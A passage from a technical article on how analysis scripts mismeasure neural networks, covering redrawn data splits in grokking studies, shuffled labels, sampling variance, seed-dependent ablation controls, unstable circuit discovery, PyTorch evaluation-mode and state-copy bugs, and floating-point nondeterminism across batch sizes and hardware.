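*Excluded loss* depends directly on the split because it is measured on the training pairs, after the key frequencies have been removed from the network's scores. Removing these frequencies barely raises the loss of a network that relies on memory, but greatly raises the loss of one that relies on the general method. Excluded loss therefore falls during memorisation and rises during circuit formation, and the rise is direct evidence of a change that the ordinary losses do not show.

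After a redraw, 70% of the pairs in the script's average excluded loss are pairs the network was not trained on. Suppose excluded loss on the true training pairs rises from near 0 to 2 during circuit formation, while on the untrained pairs it stays at 4.73. The script's average would rise from 3.31 to 3.91. The curve would be high throughout, as if the network had depended on the key frequencies from the beginning.

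*Restricted loss* is the loss calculated using only the constant term and the key frequencies. The definition does not specify which pairs to average over, but the choice probably matters little. Balcells calculated a very similar metric on the training pairs and on all pairs, and got the same value for both. If the average is the same for trained and untrained pairs, mixing them does not change it.

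The remaining two measures, the Gini coefficient and the sum of the squared weights, are computed from the weights alone, so redrawing the split during analysis doesn't affect them. The Gini coefficient measures how far the network's weights concentrate on a few frequencies, and it rises sharply during cleanup. Balcells found that the sum of squares was about 3.5 times larger just after memorisation than after grokking. With a redrawn split, these curves would still show the network discarding a large memorised solution, but the accuracy curves would show no sign of memorisation. That contradiction might be the best clue in the results that the split was redrawn.

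A written definition of a measure that doesn't match the code can cause the same error, even if nobody redraws the split. Balcells's text defines excluded loss over the entire dataset, but his code selects the training pairs. Anyone who rewrote the function from the text would average over all 12,769 pairs, of which 30% were used in training, and would get the same distorted curve.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's Fourier fraction is the share of variation in the hidden activations that depends only on *a* + *b*. They calculate it over every pair, so it doesn't need the split. They do need the split for a second measure, in which they fit a new output layer to the hidden activations of the training pairs and test it on the rest to find out whether the network's features already support correct answers. In 20 runs with modulus 31, this refitted layer reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 updates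 before the network did.

The mixture formula cannot predict how a redraw would affect that result, because different training pairs would produce a different output layer. Each of the 20 runs also had its own random split, so a script that applied run 1's split to all 20 networks would use the wrong split for 19 of them.

### Checkpoints that include their split

Saving the split with the weights avoids the need to reconstruct it. The file for *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer* contains 250 checkpoints, the loss history, and the positions of the 3,830 training pairs and 8,939 test pairs in the full list. An analysis script can use them directly:

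```python
saved = torch.load("grokking_demo.pth", weights_only=False)
train, test = saved["train_indices"], saved["test_indices"]

logits = model(all_pairs)[:, -1]
train_loss = cross_entropy(logits[train], labels[train])
test_loss = cross_entropy(logits[test], labels[test])
```

The page also lists the seeds, 999 for the model and 598 for the split. The stored positions are safer, because a seed gives the right split only if the script repeats the original shuffle exactly. Written descriptions can also be wrong. This page gives the network's size as about 2.5 million parameters, but the layer sizes it lists add up to roughly 226,000.

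Stored positions still depend on the order of the full list. Position 130 is the pair (1, 17) if the list goes through every *b* for each *a*, but (17, 1) if it goes through every *a* for each *b*. With the wrong order, the script would reverse every training pair, and only about 30% of the reversed pairs would be in the original training set. Saving the pairs themselves would prevent this.

Such errors can be found by comparing the loss a script calculates with the saved loss history. BurnyCoder's *Modular Multiplication Transformer* shares a similar file with 400 checkpoints and the loss and accuracy for all 40,000 epochs. If a script loads the checkpoint from epoch 5,000 and calculates a training loss of 3.3 where the file has nearly zero, the split is the first thing to suspect.

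The training history used as a reference has to come from the same run as the network being analyzed. The published network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 and finished its cleanup around epoch 14,000. The reproduction on Hugging Face used 9, 33, 36, 38 and 55 and finished around epoch 16,600, so the published curves would be a poor reference for the reproduction.

### Resuming training after a redraw

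So far the redraw has changed only the measurements, and rerunning the script with the right split would correct them. But a training script that redraws the split and then continues training changes the network.

In *A subtle mistake in Chapter 7*, Zoltan, a fast.ai user, reported a suspiciously high accuracy of 98% on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs. Fast.ai's deep learning textbook teaches progressive resizing, in which an image classifier trains on small images first and then on larger ones. Zoltan traced the high accuracy to the book's data-loading function, which makes a new random 80/20 split each time the program calls it. When he called it again for the larger images, the network had already trained on most of the images in the new validation set.

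The mixture formula gives a rough estimate of the true accuracy. About 80% of the new validation images would have come from the old training set. If the network classified all of those correctly, an overall score of 98% would mean 90% accuracy on the images it had never seen, since 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 90% = 98%. The estimate is rough because the network kept training after the redraw and may have forgotten some of the earlier images. Zoltan suggests a fixed seed or a split based on the dataset's folders. The folders are more dependable because they don't rely on a shuffle.

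In the modular-addition experiment, a redraw would move about 2,681 pairs from the test set to the training set and the same number the other way. If training then resumed, the network would have trained on about 6,511 pairs in all, or 51% of the total. Restoring the original split would not make the test fair, because the network would have trained on 30% of the original test pairs. Only the roughly 6,258 pairs that were in neither training set would still give a fair test, and a researcher could identify them only with a record of both splits.

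If the network had only memorised its training data, its training loss would jump at the restart from almost zero to about 3.3, which is easy to see in a log, whereas the loss of a network that had generalised would barely change. In Zoltan's case, the images changed size at the same time, so that could also have explained a jump.

Some programs redraw the split on every pass through the data. In *Data Leakage*, a question on a Google developer forum, EmmaK described an image classifier that reached a validation accuracy of about 0.5 with a fixed split. On the same images, it reached up to 0.95 with a second loading method, which reshuffled the images each time the program read them and took the first 80% for training. If each pass drew a completely new split, five passes would leave only 0.03% of the images unused for training. The "validation" accuracy would then be close to a training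 accuracy, and 0.5 would be the more believable figure.

The same mistake can affect probes, even when the model being probed never changes. Suppose a script has 500 labelled sentences and calls a splitting function twice without a fixed seed, first to get 400 sentences to train a probe and later to get 100 to test it. About 80 of the 100 test sentences will also be training sentences. A linear probe with 2,000 activations per sentence can usually fit any labels on 400 sentences, including random ones. At a layer that contains no information about the labels, it would therefore score about 90% (0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50%).

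### Data leakage in other fields

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines data leakage as a false relationship between a model's inputs and what it predicts, created by how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Leakage usually makes a model look better than it is. The paper describes eight types, several of which occur when researchers fail to keep training and test data apart. Redrawing the split before further training is leakage of this kind. Redrawing it only in the analysis script mixes the two sets in the same way, but can make a result look worse as well as better. In the addition example, it lowers measured training accuracy from 100% to 30.6%.

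A 2023 survey found leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. The running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024, has 648 papers in 30 fields. AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* says a total of about 650 is probably a "vast underestimate", because systematic checks in many fields find leakage in most of the studies they sample.

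These counts can't be used to estimate how common the mistake is in interpretability research. Interpretability is not among the listed fields, most of which are medical or biological, and the list has no separate category for redrawn splits. The counts do show that competent researchers often make this kind of mistake, and it can overturn a conclusion. In studies predicting civil wars, complex models appeared to outperform logistic regression, a much older statistical method, but the advantage disappeared when Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage.

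They also point out that most reviews examine papers without checking the code, and that nobody could have found the civil war errors by reading the papers alone. A redrawn split would be at least as hard to find that way. The paper would report a 30/70 split and perhaps a seed, and both details could be true of both the training script and the analysis script.

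## How shuffling changes a measurement on the same model

An analysis script that uses the original split can still mismeasure a model's behavior, because the script's shuffling and sampling can change the result.

### Activations and labels in different orders

This code saves activations in shuffled order and reads the labels in file order:

```python
loader = DataLoader(sentences, batch_size=32, shuffle=True)
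acts = torch.cat([get_activations(model, b) for b in loader])
labels = torch.tensor(json.load(open("labels.json")))

probe.fit(acts[:1600], labels[:1600])
probe.score(acts[1600:], labels[1600:])
```

Row 0 of `acts` might come from sentence 731, while `labels[0]` belongs to sentence 0.

Suppose a finished probe has accuracy *a* when every row has its own label, and a fraction *m* of the test rows have a label from some other, random row. If half the labels are "true", a random label agrees with the probe's prediction half the time. The reported accuracy is therefore about

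(1 − *m*)*a* + *m*/2

A probe that is 90% accurate on correctly matched rows and 50% accurate on mismatched rows scores 86% overall when a tenth of the rows are mismatched and 70% when half are. If the script also trains the probe on mismatched rows, its accuracy on correctly matched rows falls too.

A full shuffle leaves one row in its original place on average, however large the dataset is, so *m* is practically 1 and the score is about 50%. Smaller values of *m* can arise when a script skips an example. If it drops sentence 1,500 of 2,000 for being too long, every later activation moves up one row and is paired with the preceding sentence's label. The lists differ in length, but Python's `zip` function pairs them anyway and ignores the last label.

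The damage from such a shift depends on the order of the rows. If the labels are in random order, a quarter of the rows get random labels and the probe's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. If the file lists all the true sentences and then all the false ones, the shift changes hardly any labels. If true and false sentences alternate, the shift reverses every label after the gap and accuracy falls to 70%.

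Users of general machine learning tools often report this fault. In *model.predict_generator not working with test images*, a Keras user found that an image classifier scored 99.56% with Keras's evaluation function, but its accuracy was 10.33% when the user compared its predictions with the labels in file order. Guessing among ten equally common classes would give about the same accuracy. The user had tried to turn shuffling off but wrote `shuffle='False'`, with quotation marks. Python treats any non-empty text as true, so Keras probably shuffled the images.

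Reading the same dataset twice can also misalign labels and predictions. In *Confusion Matrix Accuracy Problem*, a thread on the DeepLearning.AI forum, the posted code collects the labels in one pass through a TensorFlow dataset and the predictions in another. When a TensorFlow dataset is shuffled, it normally uses a new order for each pass, even with a fixed seed. Another forum member told the poster that the labels did not line up with the examples.

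In *Task3 Metric Confusion*, a competition entrant classifying medical images into seven classes had scores stuck at around 0.15, close to the chance level of about 0.14. Another entrant had fixed a similar problem by turning off shuffling, which had matched image names with the wrong predictions in the submission file.

OSU NLP Group's *Module saev.data* documents a format for storing the activations used to train sparse autoencoders. Users can read the file quickly in random order for training, or more slowly by position to inspect particular examples. A script that reads activations in random order but looks up labels by position will pair activations with the wrong labels.

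Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, compared how pairs of language models represent the same prompts, using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score from 0 to 1. Halfway through the models, the average score was 0.84. As a control, they misaligned the rows by shuffling which prompts were paired across the two models, and the average fell to 0.01. Someone who did this by accident could conclude that the models have almost nothing in common.

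A linear map predicting one model's activations from the other's explained 27% of the variation (*R*² = 0.27) with the correct pairing, but *R*² was −1.44 after a shuffle. A negative value means the map did worse than predicting the average activation for each topic.

#### Unbalanced classes

The fault is harder to notice when one class is much more common. If a fraction *p* of the labels are "harmless" and the probe predicts "harmless" for a fraction *q* of the rows, random labels agree with its predictions at a rate of

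*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

With *p* = *q* = 0.9, the measured accuracy of a probe with a true accuracy of 95% would drop to 82%, which looks like a moderately good result. If the script also trains the probe on mismatched rows, the probe may learn to answer "harmless" every time and score 90%. With 99% harmless examples, these scores become 98% and 99%.

Averaging the accuracy on harmless examples with the accuracy on harmful ones reveals the problem. When the labels are unrelated to the predictions, the probe gets a fraction *q* of the harmless examples right and 1 − *q* of the harmful ones, so the average is 50% whatever *p* and *q* are.

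### Scoring a random sample

Running a large model on every test example is slow, so scripts often score a random sample. Suppose a checkpoint's true accuracy is *p*, and two scripts each draw their own *n* examples from a large dataset. The difference between their scores has a standard error of

√[2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

With 80% accuracy and 200 examples, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. About 95% of the differences will be smaller than 7.8 points, so one script could report 83% and the other 76%. A difference of at least 5 points would occur about one time in five. Cutting the standard error to 1 point would take 3,200 examples in each sample. Scoring the same 200 examples in both scripts would remove this source of disagreement.

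The formula slightly overstates the standard error when the dataset is small. If both samples of 200 come from the same 400 sentences, they share about 100, and the standard error falls to 2.8 points.

Sampling can also create a pattern across layers. Suppose a script tests probes at 24 layers, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and draws 200 new examples for each layer. The best layer will beat the worst by about 11 percentage points on average. A researcher could easily mistake the best layer for a real peak, but with another seed the peak would probably appear at a different layer.

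### Taking the first rows of a file

A script that takes the first *k* rows instead of sampling at random uses the same sample every time, but that sample may not represent the dataset. Suppose a file lists 5,000 true sentences followed by 5,000 false ones, and a model correctly classifies 95% of the true sentences and 65% of the false ones. Its accuracy is 80% overall but about 95% on the first 200 rows. It is also about 95% on the first 2,000, so a larger sample can make the wrong estimate look more precise.

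This happened in one part of Armstrong and colleagues' study, which tested whether an interpretability tool built for one language model would work in another. One tool was a probe that separates positive from negative film reviews. To transfer it, they fitted a linear map between the two models' activations on 5,400 ordinary questions, then refitted the map with some unlabelled reviews added. They measured how much less accurate the transferred probe was than a probe built in the second model, averaged over 110 pairs of models.

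Armstrong and colleagues ran the experiment with five seeds. In the original run, accuracy did not rise steadily as they added reviews, but the other four seeds did not show this pattern. The original run took the first *k* reviews instead of a random selection, so its small subsets were all positive, as they explain in an appendix. The map can learn little from such subsets about the difference between positive and negative reviews, which the probe needs.

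The appendix gives the average and range across the five runs, from which the average of the other four can be calculated:

| Reviews added | Average of five runs | Lowest run | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4.1 | −5.7 | −3.7 |
| 25 | −4.0 | −8.4 | −2.9 |
| 50 | −1.7 | −6.9 | −0.4 |
| 100 | −1.3 | −7.4 | +0.2 |
| 256 | +0.2 | −2.4 | +0.9 |

All figures are percentage points relative to the second model's own probe. The paper separately reports that the four later seeds averaged −3.6 with 10 reviews and +0.8 with 256. These averages match the last column to within rounding, so the original run was almost certainly the lowest at both sizes. If it was also the lowest at the sizes in between, the other four runs improved at every step, while the original got worse between 10 and 25 reviews and was still poor at 100.

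The selection rule may not explain the whole gap, because the original run still did worst with 256 reviews, when the script used every review available to the map. Some other random choice, such as which reviews defined the probe, probably contributed.

The fault has little effect on the paper's main conclusion, which relies on the full 256 reviews. But it makes the method look worse with small samples, because the five-run averages include the original run. The test of refusal (a model declining a request) avoided the problem because its subsets contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

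Random selection removes the bias, but the results still vary with the seed. For a tool that picks answers to science questions, adding ten randomly chosen questions to the map recovered between 14% and 65% of the benefit of the second model's own tool. With 200 questions, the range was 84% to 95%. The seeds also changed other choices, but the range with no added questions was only 4% to 22%, so the choice of the ten questions probably caused much of the variation.

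### Random controls in ablation experiments

Sampling can also affect which parts of the model an experiment changes. Ablation means switching off part of a model to see whether a behaviour depends on it. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) used ablation to study attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text. The behaviour was copying a repeated pattern, where the model should predict B after reading A B, some filler and A again.

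Xu switched off the heads that seemed to do the copying, then switched off an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. If copying fails only in the first case, those heads probably matter specifically. Most of the paper uses a single seed to choose the random heads. In an appendix, Xu repeated one version of this control with eight more seeds on three models:

| Model | Accuracy with all heads on | Original control | Average of eight new controls | Range of the eight |
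|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65% to 28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75% to 1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85% to 15.60% |

The original seed gave a typical result for OLMo 1B but the highest of the nine for Pythia 1B. Of the eight new seeds for Pythia 1B, one gave 28.30% and the other seven averaged about 5%, close to the model's normal accuracy. A researcher who ran only the original seed might conclude that switching off random heads in these layers makes the model nine times better at copying, but the new seeds do not support that as a general claim.

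An unlucky seed could have caused the opposite error. Switching off the 11 heads that Xu's test selected in Pythia 1B reduced accuracy to zero. In the random control with the lowest accuracy, switching off random heads reduced it to 0.65%, so with that seed alone, the selected heads would have looked hardly more important than random ones.

Xu attributes the Pythia result to variation between seeds and could not find a mechanism behind it. But the seed here determines which heads the script switches off, so different seeds give different experiments. With 2,000 test sequences, a score of 36% has a standard error of only about 1 point, so switching off the same heads should give a similar result on new sequences of the same kind. The large effect of switching off that particular set still needs an explanation in terms of the model.

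Xu recommends at least five seeds when a random control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one seed adequate when the effect is small. But one seed can't show how much the effect varies between seeds. If the first control for Pythia 1B had scored 5%, nobody would have seen a reason to run the others. Using several seeds from the start is safer, especially since each control needs only one more pass through the test sequences.

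### Prompt pairs and circuit discovery

Activation patching copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how the output changes. For example, a researcher might run a model on "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", and copy in activations from a version with different names. If copying one connection's activations changes the answer, that connection probably helps identify the right name.

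The effect of patching a connection depends on the pair of prompts. Méloux and colleagues calculated exact patching scores for each connection in GPT-2 small and found that a connection's standard deviation across pairs was often close to half its average. With 25 pairs, the average score would then have a standard error of 10%, and the averages from two scripts that each drew their own pairs would typically differ by about 14%. Exact patching is slow because GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so researchers often use a faster approximation called edge attribution patching. The standard deviation of its scores often exceeded their average, which would at least double both percentages.

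Circuit discovery keeps the connections whose scores pass some cutoff, so a small change in a score can move a connection in or out of the circuit.

To measure this, Méloux and colleagues made 100 new versions of each dataset by drawing examples at random with replacement, so some examples appeared several times and others not at all. They ran the whole discovery procedure on each version. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks were naming the right person, as above, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a date range with a later year.

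They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 20 connections each that share 10 have an index of 10/30, or 0.33.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the right person | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
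| Later year | not reported | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The average was 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one of these eight results reaches it. For that result, all 100 versions of the data gave the same circuit.

A low score does not always mean the method found a different mechanism. Some of the Llama circuits had only about seven connections. With seven, replacing one connection lowers the index to 0.75, and replacing two lowers it to 0.56. The index also counts every connection equally, so two circuits could share the important connections and differ only in minor ones, as the paper acknowledges.

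Circuits changed less when the researchers generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts than when they resampled the data. For the five combinations of model and task included in all three tests, the average index was 0.43 with resampling, 0.75 with new datasets and 0.80 with paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual connections. That may be right, but the tests seem to differ in other ways. On the naming task, the Llama 3.2 1B circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of examples after resampling and 15% with new datasets. Resampling alone probably would not cause such a large difference.

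Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use repeated sampling to find the stable parts of a circuit. Their method deletes each example with probability *p*<sub>del</sub>, runs circuit discovery on what is left, and repeats this many times. It keeps a component that appears in more than a fraction *τ* of the runs, rejects one that is absent from more than *τ*, and makes no decision about the rest. With a chosen level of statistical confidence, the decisions it does make will stay the same after any *r* additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset, where

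*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − *τ*)/log *p*<sub>del</sub>⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. Deleting 90% of the examples each time and setting *τ* to 0.95 gives *r* = 5. With 50% deletion, *r* is 0 and the guarantee covers no changes at all.

The resulting circuits were also smaller. On language tasks, they had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary circuits, with equal or better accuracy. The guarantee does not cover two scripts that each draw their own 200 prompts from a large collection, because nearly all the prompts will differ. However, Anani and colleagues found that their circuits held up better on new kinds of images, which suggests the method may help with larger changes, though without a guarantee.

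### Measurements that do not depend on order

Their guarantee does not depend on the order of the examples, because the discovery methods they use rely on statistics such as averages. If batching does not affect the model's outputs, shuffling a full, fixed dataset does not change plain accuracy, which is based on a count of correct answers. It also does not change a mean, except that rounding can alter the last digits.

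Some measurements allow a shuffle only if it moves matching rows together:

| Measurement on a full dataset | All rows shuffled together | Labels or one model's rows shuffled separately |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No change | Near chance |
| Average activation | Rounding only | Not affected, as it uses no labels |
| Difference between the average activations of two classes | Rounding only | Near zero |
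| Centred kernel alignment between two models | Rounding only | Near zero |
| Linear probe with one exact solution | Rounding only | Near chance |
| Linear probe trained in batches for a fixed time | May change | Near chance |

An average can still depend on order if the code calculates it in batches. If a script splits the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into batches of 128 and averages the 79 batch scores, each of the 16 images in the final batch counts eight times as much as any other image. For a model with 80% accuracy, shuffling would then move the result by about 0.1 percentage points from run to run. This difference is too small to change most conclusions but much larger than a rounding error, so it indicates a mistake in the code. Dividing the total number of correct answers by 10,000 would fix it.

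## Same weights, different computation

Two scripts can load the same checkpoint, read the same examples in the same order and still record different activations, because their code can use the weights differently. The activations may differ only in the last few digits, or one script may in effect be running a different model.

### Training mode and evaluation mode

Dropout and batch normalization layers behave differently in PyTorch's training and evaluation modes. A newly built model starts in training mode, and loading weights into it doesn't change that. The analysis script has to call `model.eval()`, as the loading example in PyTorch's *Saving and Loading Models* does. Many scripts instead wrap their code in `torch.no_grad()`, which saves memory but leaves the model in training mode.

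Dropout, the first of these layers, sets each activation to zero with probability *p* in training mode and divides the rest by 1 − *p*, which keeps the average the same. An activation of size *x* then has a standard deviation of *x*√(*p*/(1 − *p*)), or a third of *x* when *p* is 0.1. Two passes over the same sentence give different activations, but if the script sets a seed, the errors repeat exactly on every run. Reordering the examples changes which activations each one loses, so the errors change too, and the problem looks just like a shuffling fault. Dropout also draws random numbers, so it can change a later shuffle in the same script.

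The other kind is batch normalisation, which is common in image models. It subtracts a mean from each activation and divides by a standard deviation. In evaluation mode, both come from running averages saved in the checkpoint. In training mode, they come from the current batch, so shuffling the images can change the model's answers. For example, an activation of 3 becomes 0 if the other two images in its batch have activations of 1 and 5, but −1.2 if they have 5 and 7.

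If a file lists all the cats before all the dogs, most batches contain only one class, and batch normalisation removes the average difference between the classes. A probe might then miss a distinction that the model represents clearly.

Training mode also changes the loaded model. By default, each batch moves PyTorch's running averages a tenth of the way towards its own statistics, so after 22 batches the checkpoint's values make up only about 10% of the averages. Calling `model.eval()` afterwards does not restore the old averages, so the script has to reload the checkpoint.

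### A saved state that keeps changing

PyTorch's `state_dict()` function returns references to a model's live weights. The documentation warns that a "best" state kept this way will go on changing as training continues:

```python
best = model.state_dict()              # changes with the model
best = deepcopy(model.state_dict())    # stays as it is now
```

A script that collected ten states by the first method would end up with ten references to the final weights, so any measure of progress through training would have the same value at all ten points. Writing each state to disk avoids this.

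In July 2026, Giles Thomas corrected this fault in the code for *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (2026). The code compared 16 language models, two with OpenAI's weights and 14 that he had trained. It fine-tuned each model to follow instructions, checked the loss on validation data after each epoch, and stopped when the loss rose. It was then supposed to restore the previous epoch's weights before the model answered the test questions and GPT-5.5 scored the answers. But the stored weights had kept changing as training continued, so restoring them did nothing, and each model was tested with the weights from the epoch in which its loss had risen.

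Thomas also noticed that the code calculated validation loss from only the first five batches. He switched to the full validation set in the same rerun. These eight models include all those whose number of epochs changed:

| Model | Epochs, old and new | Score, old and new | Rank, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI medium | 2, 2 | 41.62, 42.41 | 1, 1 |
| OpenAI small | 2, 2 | 26.73, 26.11 | 2, 2 |
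| JAX, no attention bias, no dropout | 3, 5 | 14.66, 20.72 | 11, 3 |
| JAX, no attention bias, with dropout | 4, 7 | 12.94, 16.98 | 15, 8 |
| Cloud FineWeb, 8x A100 40 GiB | 7, 6 | 20.71, 19.45 | 3, 4 |
| 1xrtx3090-stacked-interventions | 4, 4 | 17.79, 13.68 | 6, 11 |
| Cloud FineWeb, 8x B200 | 4, 4 | 16.03, 11.82 | 8, 13 |
| Local FineWeb | 7, 7 | 13.73, 8.93 | 13, 16 |

It isn't possible to tell from the new ranking how much each correction mattered. Copying the weights changes which epoch's weights are tested, relative to the stopping point, and a larger validation set can move the stopping point. Both may have happened for the model that rose from 11th to 3rd. Thomas would need to run the code with each correction alone to separate their effects. He also suspects he used the wrong dropout setting for the two JAX models the first time, which would be a third change.

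The validation set affects the result only by deciding when training stops, so it probably made no difference to the 13 models whose number of epochs stayed the same. Three of those models lost between four and five points, more than the point or two that Thomas attributes to inconsistent scoring. He tentatively suspects that the extra epoch had been helping them. His main finding held, since both OpenAI models still scored higher than all of his own.

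### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network to a fixed number of significant digits and round after each operation. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1000 + 4 = 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1000 + 8 gives the exact answer, 1008, which rounds to 1010.

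Ordinary single precision keeps about seven digits, so rounding errors are much smaller, but they still depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example with eight numbers that should sum to zero. Shuffling them 10,000 times produced 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

A language model adds up hundreds or thousands of products to calculate one activation. To save time, the software divides a long sum among several processor cores and then combines the partial sums. The number of threads, the type of GPU and the batch size can affect how the software divides the work. PyTorch therefore does not guarantee bitwise identical results for an example processed alone and the same example processed in a batch.

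### The effect of batch size

Thinking Machines Lab found that the forward pass of a language model, which turns an input into an output, normally contains no operation whose result depends on the unpredictable order in which GPU cores finish. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same bits each time. People often blame differing results on this order, and it can affect training, for instance when some attention routines calculate gradients.

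The usual cause is the batch size. With many examples in a batch, each core can add up all the numbers for one example. With only a few, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each example's sum among several cores, which changes the order of addition.

An online service groups requests from different users, so its batch size depends on how busy it is. To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the language model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times. The temperature was 0, so the model always chose its most likely next token (a word or part of a word). The model produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

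Thinking Machines Lab then replaced the routines with batch-invariant ones, which add the numbers for each example in the same order at any batch size. After this change, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 responses took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

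Batch size can also vary within an analysis script, because the last batch is often smaller than the rest. If shuffling moves an example into or out of that batch, its activations may differ slightly between runs even when every other setting is the same.

### How a rounding difference grows

In a single forward pass, a rounding difference usually stays small. An activation might be 0.731204 in one script and 0.731206 in the other, which would hardly affect an average or a probe's accuracy. But the difference can matter when the output of the model or the analysis depends on which of two nearly equal values is larger. In the Feynman test, a small difference changed one token, and the model then generated the rest of its response based on that token.

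Mixture-of-experts models make such choices internally. They score their many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts have almost equal scores, rounding can change which one is used. *Special Cases*, a documentation page for the popular interpretability library TransformerLens, warns that this can greatly amplify small errors. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, so other models may produce fewer than 80 different texts.

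Training can amplify a small difference even without a choice between nearly equal options, because each update starts from the weights that the last one produced. If a difference of one part in ten million grew by 1% per update, it would be as large as the weights themselves after about 1,600 updates. Training can also shrink a difference. A linear probe with one best solution should reach nearly the same weights from slightly different starting points if it trains long enough.

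In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) measured this growth in a transformer with only 11,856 weights, trained to add two digits modulo 10. He trained it twice with each of 300 seeds, once on one CPU thread and once on four. The two runs for each seed had the same data split, batch order and starting weights. He counted a run as grokked if its accuracy on held-out sums ever reached 70%.

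The number of threads changed the outcome for 49 of the 300 seeds. Going from one thread to four lowered the best accuracy from 80% to 0% with seed 57 and raised it from 25% to 100% with seed 132. The number of runs that grokked hardly changed, from 74 on one thread to 81 on four. Four and 16 threads gave bitwise identical weights, probably because the software divided the sums the same way for both.

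Ootani also compared a CPU with a GPU on 100 seeds, using stronger weight decay. Outcomes differed for 19 seeds, although the totals were 86 and 85. With unrelated seeds, about 25 pairs would have disagreed by chance, so sharing a seed made the outcomes only slightly more alike. In the thread comparison, 49 pairs disagreed, compared with about 115 expected from unrelated seeds, so the seed still mattered considerably.

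These counts depend on the 70% threshold. At thresholds from 60% to 80%, the number of seeds with different results on the CPU and GPU ranged from 8 to 23. Ootani doesn't claim that larger models are equally sensitive. Still, rerunning a training script with its recorded seed is a risky way to replace a lost checkpoint, because the new network may not learn the same thing on another machine.

Some interpretability methods include an optimisation step, so an analysis can diverge in the same way even when the model's weights stay fixed. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied activation patching and other interventions meant to change a model's answer. They planted hidden pathways in language models. These pathways were inactive on the study's normal prompts but could become active during an intervention. Liu and Chen then tested whether detectors could identify which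 successful interventions relied on a planted pathway.

They repeated one GPT-2 experiment on a second GPU with the same code, settings and seed:

| Measurement | Original GPU | Nvidia H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful interventions | 1,024 | 853 |
| Successes that relied on a planted pathway | 246 (24%) | 66 (8%) |
| Score of a detector from earlier work | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Score of one of Liu and Chen's detectors | 0.86 | 0.76 |

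The detector score is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen success that relied on a pathway above a randomly chosen success that did not, so 0.5 is chance. The earlier detector's score changed most, by 0.21, and on the second GPU the detector looked useless. But the two GPUs produced different sets of successful interventions, so the change doesn't show that the detector would score the same intervention differently.

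Liu and Chen blame two steps. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a direction in activation space that controls the answer, and singular value decomposition finds the main directions along which activations vary. Each direction from the decomposition is equally valid when reversed, and rounding can decide which version the software returns. If the code then combines these directions using fixed random numbers, reversing one changes the combination, so a tiny rounding difference can have a large effect without growing gradually.

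This was one experiment repeated once, so 0.21 should not be taken as a typical difference between GPUs. Library versions may also have differed. Liu and Chen report their experiments only as averages over many configurations, which is sensible given these results.

Mismatched programs can also disrupt training. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates a language model's answers while another updates the model's weights. Thinking Machines Lab compared three training runs. In one, the two programs calculated slightly different probabilities and nothing corrected for this, and the model's performance collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly in the other two runs, one with a standard correction for the mismatch and one in which the programs matched exactly.

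### Interpretability libraries that change the weights

Analysis scripts often run a model through an interpretability library instead of the code that trained it. The library may change the weights when it loads them, to make the model easier to study. TransformerLens did this by default until version 3. According to its migration guide, the new loading method keeps the weights as Hugging Face supplies them, and users must call `enable_compatibility_mode()` to get the old processing. A script that loads GPT-2 with the old method can therefore record different activations from one that uses the new method.

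One of these changes is called folding. Many language models use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of an activation vector, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by learned weights *w* and adds a bias *b*. If the next layer multiplies by a matrix *W* and adds a bias *B*, the two steps can become one:

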